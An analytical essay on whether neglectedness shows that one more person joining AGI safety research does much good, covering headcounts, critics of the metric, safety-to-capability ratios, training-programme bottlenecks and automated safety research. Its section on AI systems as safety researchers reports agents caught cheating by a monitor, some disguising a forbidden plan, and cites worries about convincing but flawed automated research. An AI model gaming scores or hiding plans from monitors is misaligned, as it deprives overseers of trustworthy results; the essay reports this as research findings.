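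The result applies to opportunities that society almost takes. If nobody has seriously considered an opportunity, it could be arbitrarily bad. The relevant comparison is between you and whoever cares least about the problem but still contributes to solving it. If everyone who funds AGI safety worries about extinction as much as you do, K is 1, however little the rest of the world cares. You would still have an advantage if those donors had run out of money.

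### How well do people choose in practice?

When Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, he expected donors to follow good stories and leave many excellent opportunities unfunded. In GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), he reported finding fewer such opportunities than he had expected. In 2012 GiveWell could not identify any major foundation working to improve research methods across science, but when it looked more closely it found several that were interested. Asteroid detection already had substantial funding, though it sounds far-fetched enough to scare donors away. US government spending on biodefence had grown from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in the 2010 budget.

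Karnofsky concluded that there is no easy way to tell which areas lack money, since one or two unusual donors can fully fund a small area. He still thought that some causes were extremely underfunded compared with others and that hardly any donors chose causes strategically. *How efficient is the charitable market* says he did not show that charity is an efficient market, though people sometimes cite him for this. One of his readers pointed out that investors all measure their results in money, whereas donors have no common unit for the good they do.

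Karnofsky also warned that if an opportunity looks excellent and ignored only because you value something very differently from everyone else, you have some reason to doubt your values. He didn't consider this reason overwhelming, and it is weaker if people have selfish motives for ignoring the problem.

### Why a field might be small

*Neglectedness is not enough* argues that a small headcount helps to identify a good problem only if its cause has nothing to do with how important or tractable the problem is. The common causes differ in this respect:

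| Why few people work on the problem | Effect on the case for joining |
|---|---|
| Nobody can make progress on it | Weakens it |
| Nobody can make progress on it yet | Weakens it until circumstances change |
| People think the problem isn't real | Weakens it if they have good evidence |
| The benefits go to people who can't pay, such as future generations | Strengthens it |
| The harm is unlikely or hard to imagine | Strengthens it, if the risk is large enough to matter |
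| The work looks odd or might harm a career | Strengthens it |

*Market efficiency of philanthropy* suggests that work on global catastrophes may lack money partly because of scope insensitivity, people's tendency to care little more about a huge harm than about a much smaller one. Donors may also avoid projects that could look foolish afterwards, which would rule out most attempts to prevent an unlikely disaster.

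A field is usually small for several reasons. Suppose problem B has ten times as many workers as problem A, and you can show that a factor of five comes from A's beneficiaries being unable to pay. The remaining factor of two might reflect a real difference in merit. If the two problems otherwise looked equally good, one more person would do between five and ten times as much good working on A as on B.

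It also matters whether solving the problem would be rewarded. According to *Neglectedness is not enough*, researchers who made progress on forecasting or international cooperation would soon gain recognition in their disciplines, and governments would have selfish reasons to use the results. If few people work on those problems anyway, it is probably because the problems are very hard. They may still be worth trying because success would matter so much, but the small number of people working on them doesn't strengthen the case for trying.

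According to the same post, some kinds of neglect will probably last longer than others. People can ignore animals or distant strangers indefinitely without being harmed themselves. But people who misjudge a danger to themselves have a reason to correct the mistake. The post's examples are climate change and AI, which received more attention as the dangers became more visible. Someone who joins such a field early might do more good by persuading others to join than by doing research.

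### Two critics of the measure

*Against neglectedness* criticizes the way 80,000 Hours uses headcounts. It argues that work on some problems brings almost no benefit until the whole task is finished, and suggests that making AI safe may be one of them. If the task takes a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally, and joining early has no special value. But this assumes that people know how much work the task takes. In Cotton-Barratt's model, returns diminish when people don't know this.

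The essay's second objection is that a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, so we should judge each problem together with the person who would work on it. Somebody might achieve far more in a crowded field that suits them than in an empty one that doesn't. A reply from 80,000 Hours said that its framework already includes personal fit, which can make up to a hundredfold difference between problems. Under logarithmic returns, that is as large as the advantage of joining a field of 1,100 people rather than one of 110,000. Someone who knows they are unusually good at one kind of work can therefore reasonably ignore quite large differences in headcount.

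The essay also criticizes 80,000 Hours for listing $8 billion a year of American government spending as an argument against working on climate change. It argues that an entrepreneur wouldn't avoid an industry just because somebody had invested a lot in it. One reader replied that in a crowded field somebody else would probably have done your work anyway. The essay's author answered that this depends on how many people the field has compared with how many it needs. A field with a third of the people it needs has more room than one with half, even if the first is much larger.

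The headcount argument depends on people within a field choosing well enough to do the most useful tasks first. The author pointed out that people who choose that well should also choose the best field, so a large field would be a good sign. A reader answered that people think much more carefully about what to do within a field than about which field to enter. That seems plausible, because a cancer researcher compares cancer projects all the time but may never have compared cancer research with pandemic prevention.

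However, the author had evidence that people don't always choose well within a field either. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, only four seemed to focus on factory farming, which the author considers by far the most important near-term problem for animals. If so, a newcomer who chooses better than average may find excellent opportunities even in a crowded field, although returns still diminish when people choose badly.

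80,000 Hours replied that objections like these probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing their order. It had already allowed for them in its overall judgement, which put the two closer together than its formula did.

Feng considers diminishing returns a safe assumption when people can do the work in separate pieces, the benefits of the pieces add up, and no piece depends on the others. Malaria nets fit these conditions well, since one family's net works about as well whether or not the next village has any. The assumption may fail when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, or when people get better with practice.

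Feng's main example is solar power. Investors put $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, which still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. A donor who prefers neglected technologies would favour geothermal energy, although more investment in solar would keep cutting its costs and encourage people to build grids and storage. The example shows that a well-funded technology can still have a lot of useful work left, but not that a donor should pay for it, since private investors may do so anyway.

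Feng also distinguishes a shortage of money from a shortage of people, and thinks AI safety may have plenty of money but too few people with the right skills. In reply to *Against neglectedness*, 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. By this formula, if funding quadruples while the number of people stays the same, one more person adds twice as much as before. So more funding can make a field less neglected by one measure but more worth joining.

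Conversely, a field with little money may have no project that could use more. Feng thinks adding people to such a field may achieve little, and would rather ask whether money, talent or something else is holding the work back. This is a better question than how many people work there, but answering it requires studying each field.

### Headcounts as a first sort

Many defenders of neglectedness would say they use it only to decide what to study. There are an enormous number of problems, and a rough headcount takes an afternoon, while a serious estimate of importance or tractability can take months. Headcounts can also draw attention to problems that people dismiss just because nobody works on them. 80,000 Hours adds that people often have to prepare for opportunities they can't assess directly because those opportunities don't exist yet.

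Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, suspects that people count workers or dollars because it is easy, then treat the count as if it were marginal value, without considering how returns change as more workers or dollars are added.

*Against neglectedness* also argues that 80,000 Hours should have said so if it meant headcounts only as a first way to sort problems, instead of giving them the same weight as importance and tractability. It adds that even a brief look at a problem provides better evidence than its headcount. The author reports suggesting climate change to other people several times and hearing only that it wasn't very neglected.

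When first screening problems, it seems safer to treat a small headcount as a reason to investigate than to treat a large one as a reason to stop. Studying a small field that was wrongly selected wastes a few weeks, but if a large field is wrongly rejected, nobody looks at it again and the mistake may never be discovered. Headcount alone is not enough to decide on a career change.

### Why did so few people work on AGI safety?

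Karnofsky once used the selection argument against AGI safety. He first heard about the risk in 2007, and describes his reaction in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, so he assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. By 2012 he thought the experts might be unconcerned because advanced AI could work as a tool that answers questions rather than as an agent that pursues its own goals.

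He then tried to find out whether he was right. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the risk or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. In June 2014 he wrote that he was trying to tell whether people were inactive out of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or were failing to act when action might help, though he already suspected the second.

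After the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Karnofsky heard that many of its points were new to AI researchers. He found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no researcher make his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that researchers had no hidden counterarguments. Karnofsky (2016), *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concludes that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risk. The risk didn't belong to any branch of computer science, so nobody had the job of assessing it.

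Karnofsky looked for the model's e and found that few people had any information about it. This is a good way to test the selection argument, but he relied heavily on his own judgement of the criticisms and on what friends told him about their colleagues.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that showed AI researchers part of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argued that a very advanced system might do exactly what people asked for but not what they wanted. Of those who answered, 63% thought working on this problem was less valuable at the time than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. Ignorance of the argument can't fully explain their answers, since they had read at least part of it.

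Yet 47% of the researchers in the same survey wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and only 11% wanted less. The two results are compatible, since "AI safety research" covers much more than Russell's problem. Some researchers may also have thought that the problem was real but that it was too early to study it.

It was reasonable to worry that alignment work was premature. If AGI was decades away, later researchers would have more capable systems to experiment on and a better idea of what could go wrong. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) argues, more harshly, that people who built AI systems ignored alignment because its theory set no limits on where it applied and was therefore "vacuous". If critics like these were right, someone who joined the field in 2010 could have been one of its first few dozen members and still have had little useful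 work to do.

### What does the field's later growth prove?

By the available estimates, the number of people in technical safety research grew about twentyfold between 2017 and 2025. People who had long argued for the work can see this as proof that the earlier neglect was a mistake. Karnofsky now thinks there is plenty of easy work, such as training AI systems to do alignment research (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). He has since joined Anthropic, and his wife is its president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in its success.

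Opinion among researchers has moved in the same direction. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to have higher priority, compared with 47% in 2016, although the two surveys defined safety differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that 54% considered Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field. But 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, and respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on.

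Sceptics can cite that last answer as support, since well-informed people might sensibly avoid a problem that experts consider important but unusually hard. But the question compared safety with other problems in AI, and researchers may have answered it without considering how many people already worked on each problem.

Sceptics also explain the growth in other ways. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that AI companies use alignment research to market themselves as benefiting humanity, and quotes earlier criticism that the field settled on a narrow set of technical solutions. If so, more staff may not mean more progress. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) grants that the research gives useful insight into how models fail, but argues that nobody can give general guarantees that a system will behave well, and that society should spend more now on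 limiting the harm AI does.

Some sceptics have gone further and called safety research a scheme to collect money. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers that safety researchers are a small minority, and that humanity would be better off if safety turned out to be easy and they all lost their jobs. The second point is true but doesn't show that the researchers' motives are pure, though people can do useful work for selfish reasons.

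The growth shows that the field could absorb many more people than it had in 2017, but not that more people should have joined earlier. The field would have grown whether the early sceptics had been wrong all along or had been right to wait and changed their minds once there were capable models to study. Commercial demand or fashion could also have caused the growth.

Current safety work gives some support to the idea that waiting was reasonable. Many safety researchers now test large language models or try to make them safer, and much of that work was impossible before such models existed. But the early researchers may have developed the ideas and trained the people that made rapid growth possible. Finding out would require tracing the safety methods that work today back to their origins and counting how many depend on ideas from before 2015. If nearly all came from experiments on large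 models, the people who waited probably missed little.

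## Would one more person on AGI safety make a large difference now?

A person who joins AGI safety in autumn 2026 becomes one of about 2,000. If every doubling of the field solves another 10% of the problem, one more person solves about 0.007% of it. Whether that makes a large difference depends on the size of the risk. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, solving that much of the problem would save about 5,800 lives on average. If the chance is 0.01%, it would save about 58.

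The 10% is an invented figure, so these totals are only a starting point. Several facts about the field today would raise or lower them.

### Growth and timing

If the field grows by 21% a year, McAleese's rate for technical work, it doubles in about 3.6 years. Under logarithmic returns, a year of work in 2030 would then be worth half as much as one today. If the field grows by 30% a year, it doubles in 2.6 years.

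The answer changes if only work finished before AGI arrives counts. If returns are also logarithmic in the total work done by then, a person-year is worth the same early or late, and the value of a person's work depends on its share of that total. The table assumes the field has always grown by 21% a year, which implies about 10,500 person-years of work so far.

| AGI arrives in | Total safety work by then | Share from someone who starts now | Share from someone who trains for two years first |
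|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 18,600 person-years | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| 10 years | 70,600 person-years | 0.014% | 0.011% |

Someone who can start at once contributes about the same share of the work whether AGI comes soon or late, because a short timeline leaves everyone fewer years to work. A newcomer who needs two years of training loses two thirds of their contribution if AGI is three years away, but only a fifth if it is ten years away. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for working on AGI safety for people who already have the skills, and weaken it for students.

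Growth alone won't make the field crowded soon. At 21% a year, it would take about 15 years to grow from 2,000 people to 38,000, the lowest guess for the number of climate researchers.

The field may not need to be that large, though. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists projects of about 2,000 to 3,000 researchers each that have solved or are tackling hard technical problems, including the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the Human Genome Project and the ITER fusion experiment. The figures came from ChatGPT, so they are rough. The commenter concluded that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major problem. Another reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. Unlike AGI safety, the genome project had a known method for most of its work.

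### Safety workers against capability workers

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), the AI writer Aschenbrenner compared 300 alignment researchers with about 100,000 machine-learning researchers, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. The 300 matches McAleese's 2022 count of technical staff. The 100,000 is a guess based on the 30,000 people who attended one machine-learning conference in 2021.

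The essay, on the site For Our Posterity, also gives figures for single companies. OpenAI had about seven people on its team for aligning future systems, out of about 400 staff. DeepMind had perhaps 10 to 20 out of more than 1,000, and Anthropic 20 to 30 out of somewhat over 100. So the ratio at the companies closest to AGI was much less extreme than 1 to 300.

How safety work reduces the risk determines what a ratio implies about adding one more person. In one model, making AGI safe takes a certain amount of research, so only the amount of safety work matters. If S people work on safety and returns are logarithmic, the next person adds k/S, where k is a constant. The number of people doing capability work affects only how soon the deadline comes.

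In the other model, safety work has to keep pace with capability work, because every new generation of systems brings new ways to fail. Success then depends on S/C, where C is the number of capability workers. If success is proportional to S/C, one more safety worker adds an amount proportional to 1/C, so they do less good when more people work on capabilities. If every doubling of S/C brings the same gain, the next person again adds k/S, which does not depend on C.

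So a lopsided ratio is a reason to expect things to go badly, but it doesn't make one more safety worker more valuable in either version. The exception would be if the field were close to a threshold, such as a ratio below which safety work fails.

Aschenbrenner's ratio also compares a very wide group with a narrow one. Updated to autumn 2026, the result depends almost entirely on the boundary:

| Who is counted | Capability | Safety | Ratio |
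|---|---|---|---|
| All machine-learning researchers against technical safety staff | 100,000, if there are no more than in 2022 | 700–1,600 | 60–140 to 1 |
| All staff at the leading companies against everyone in safety | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Researchers at the leading companies against technical safety staff | 4,000–10,000 | 700–1,600 | 3–14 to 1 |
| Papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026 | 10,980 on other subjects | 999 | 11 to 1 |

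If safety research has to keep pace with capability research, its growth rate matters more than its current size. A safety field of 2,000 people that grows by 21% adds 420 in a year, but it would have to add 600 to 800 to keep up if capability research grows by 30–40%. Safety's share of papers at the large conferences has risen, however, from one for about every 65 papers on other subjects in 2023 to one for every 11 in 2026. Safety may be falling behind in staff while catching up in publications, or the staff counts may miss most of the people who write the papers.

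Aschenbrenner also thought that many of the 300 worked on theory with little connection to real AI systems, and that most of the rest used methods that would fail for systems more capable than people. If he was right, a newcomer who worked on the central problem would have joined a group much smaller than 300.

### What companies would do anyway

A safety researcher has less counterfactual impact if an AI company would have paid somebody to do the same work. Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety work. Customers don't want a model that invents facts, leaks private data or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. They can also sue if it breaks the law on their behalf. By 2023 all the leading companies were training their models on people's ratings of the answers, which Aschenbrenner thought worked pretty well for the systems of the time.

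Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* predicts that this demand will grow. It compares AI safety with cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry. Companies pay for cybersecurity because customers won't use systems they can't trust. In For Our Posterity's *Want to win the AGI race?*, Aschenbrenner makes a similar point about the worst risks, arguing that society won't let a company deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

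Both arguments rely on people noticing the danger in time. Hackers attack companies every day, so a firm that neglects security soon loses money and learns from it. If a failure first appeared in a system more capable than its makers, they would have no earlier losses to learn from. A company would also see no commercial reason to look further if it believed its test results. 80,000 Hours makes the more cautious claim that existing incentives "don't necessarily favour work on the most serious risks".

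Staff numbers for 2025 vary widely between research areas. McAleese's list has 122 FTEs in interpretability and 11 in control. It also has eight in agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems behave), four who monitor the reasoning that models write down, and two who study how AI could lock in bad values or institutions. If returns were logarithmic and equally good in each area, one more person in control would do 11 times as much good as one more in interpretability. But the returns probably aren't equally good. Many researchers doubt that agent foundations can help at all, as Aschenbrenner did.

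These categories are rough. For example, all 50 technical staff at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, are counted under evaluations, regardless of what each person works on. But even if the true number for control were three times as high, control would still be a small field.

Companies will probably do some control work themselves, since they don't want their own AI agents to damage their systems. They have much less reason to pay for independent checks on themselves. McAleese lists five FTEs who support whistleblowers at AI companies and one at a watchdog that tracks what the companies do. A company can hire excellent safety staff and still be a poor judge of whether it should release its next model. Of all the work on the list, these independent checks seem the least likely to happen unless people choose to work on them for their own sake.

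### Can the field take in more people?

The formula k/S applies when a newcomer makes the field one person larger. But if jobs are limited, the newcomer may just take one that someone else would have filled.

Applications to training programmes suggest that places are scarce. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS fellowship, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. About 120 of them, or one in 18, received offers, and 108 accepted. In summer 2022, the programme accepted a third of its applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before.

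A lack of mentors is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't fit well with the numbers in MATS's winter 2023–24 review, MATS's *Summer 2025* and MATS's *Summer 2026*:

| Programme | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 20 | 63 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors at MATS rose fivefold while the number of places for fellows less than doubled. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, which was more than MATS used. Each mentor may have less time than before, but the number of mentors can't be the only limit on places. Money, staff and the jobs that fellows move into afterwards may matter more. MATS is now expanding to three programmes a year from autumn 2026.

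*AI safety undervalues founders*, a forum post from November 2025, argues that a shortage of founders and training programmes limits the field's growth. Its author works at MATS and acknowledges a conflict of interest. The post says that applications from mentors grow by 50% a year and those from would-be researchers even faster, while the number of researchers who start work grows by only 25%. At that rate the field would be six times as large in eight years. The author wants it to be 10 to 100 times as large by then, which would take growth of 33–78% a year. The post also says that funders have sometimes deliberately held back new organisations, and that talented people prefer research because it brings more status and pay.

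If this is right, someone who founds an organisation with ten good jobs adds far more to the field than someone who takes an existing job. Critics in the comments were less optimistic. One said that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate because new people tend to drift towards easier problems that don't matter. Another argued that a larger field attracts people who want its money and prestige, and who learn to pass whatever tests they are given. This critic thought half of recent MATS fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. The author said this was incorrect and that fellows' measured technical ability had kept rising. The critic replied that mentors might just be rewarding skill in machine learning.

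Neither side had data on what the fellows later achieved. Most earlier MATS alumni work in the field, but that doesn't show whether their work is useful.

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (October 2025) covers the same shortage from the applicant's side. Its hypothetical example is Alice, a software engineer in her thirties who donates about a tenth of her income and is considering taking six months off to find a safety job. If she succeeds, her impact is the difference between her work and that of the next-best applicant. If she fails, charities lose the donations she would have made.

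The size of that difference depends on how widely talent varies. Suppose 2,200 people compete for 120 places, and ability follows an exponential distribution, so the best people are better than average but not enormously so. The average winner would then do about 3.9 times as much good in the post as the average applicant. But if one winner had never applied, somebody nearly as good would have taken the place, and the field would have lost only about a quarter of that winner's output. If a few people are vastly better than everyone else, the field loses much more when one of them doesn't apply, so it makes sense for many people to try.

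Even then, too many people may try to enter the field. In one version of the post's model, the best number of applicants for the field is around 11,600, but people keep entering until there are more than 178,000. Another applicant is worthwhile for the field only if they add at least $18,000 of good a year, while another attempt costs Alice only $690. These numbers depend on Alice's finances, which are made up, and nobody has measured how talent varies in AI safety. The model also assumes that employers always recognise the best applicant, which they surely don't.

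Even if the numbers are wrong, it is sensible for people to apply for a few jobs before they leave their current one, or to ask for a grant to fund the change and treat a refusal as a warning. According to the post, most people in Alice's position would do more good by continuing to donate. This conclusion applies less to students, who give up less by trying, and to founders of new organisations, who don't take anyone's place.

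### AI systems as safety researchers

The number of people may soon matter less than the amount of work AI systems can do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train other models to avoid ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and revealing private information.

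For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Then five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score on three to five public tests of the failure. The agents could read each other's results and try again. They weren't allowed to train on the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities didn't count.

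The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic, where much of the work took place, reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap between the untrained model's deception score and a perfect one over several runs.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

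Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The people had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents could learn from each failure. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it because some attempts score well by luck. The participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. Giving people the same number of attempts would be fairer, but it would take them far longer and cost much more. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip it trained models on, and the people were paid $150.

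The study also compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. For failures like these, one more person with ideas for training methods seems to add little.

Under logarithmic returns, AI labour lowers the value of one more person when it replaces people, but not when it makes all of them more productive by the same factor. If agents do the work of A people, and people and agents can do the same tasks, the next person adds k/(S + A). When A equals S, that is half the k/S they would add without agents. If agents instead make every researcher six times as productive, the next person brings six times as much work to a field that already does six times as much, so they still add k/S.

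Some work may even become more valuable. People still had to choose the ten failures and check that the tests measured them. Agents need a score to improve, so they are of little use against a danger nobody has recognised. Chen and colleagues point out that serious failures may appear only when a system has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. They think safety might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

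Checking the results could become another bottleneck. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems could produce convincing safety research with serious mistakes that neither people nor other systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then trust a system that wasn't safe. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents only reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some they tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The researchers had tests for judging success, which much of alignment research lacks.

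There is also plenty of work to do. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) describes alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers", with many more promising directions than people to pursue them. The agents built to relieve that shortage beat people on one open problem. If agents take over the directions where results are easy to score, newcomers can still be useful on the rest, but they will need better judgement and probably more experience. That would make the field harder to enter even if it remains short of people.

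### The same test for capability work

The headcount argument is discouraging for somebody who wants AGI to arrive sooner. Suppose that 10,000 researchers would take another ten years to build AGI, and that doubling their number would speed up progress by about 41%, as it does when λ is ½. One more researcher would then bring AGI forward by a little over four hours. The gain would be smaller if the companies keep growing, or if chips limit progress more than people do.

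Companies still have good reason to hire that researcher, since a tiny improvement in a very valuable product or a short lead over rivals can easily be worth a large salary. High pay therefore shows that one more person is valuable to the company, but not that the person affects how soon AGI arrives.

The same reasoning is awkward for people who think faster AGI would be dangerous, because it implies that one person who takes a capability job does little harm, and that one who leaves does little to slow the companies down, especially if they are quickly replaced. But a researcher who moves from a capability group of 10,000 to a technical safety field of about 1,000 makes the first 0.01% smaller and the second 0.1% larger, so nearly all of the benefit comes from their safety work.
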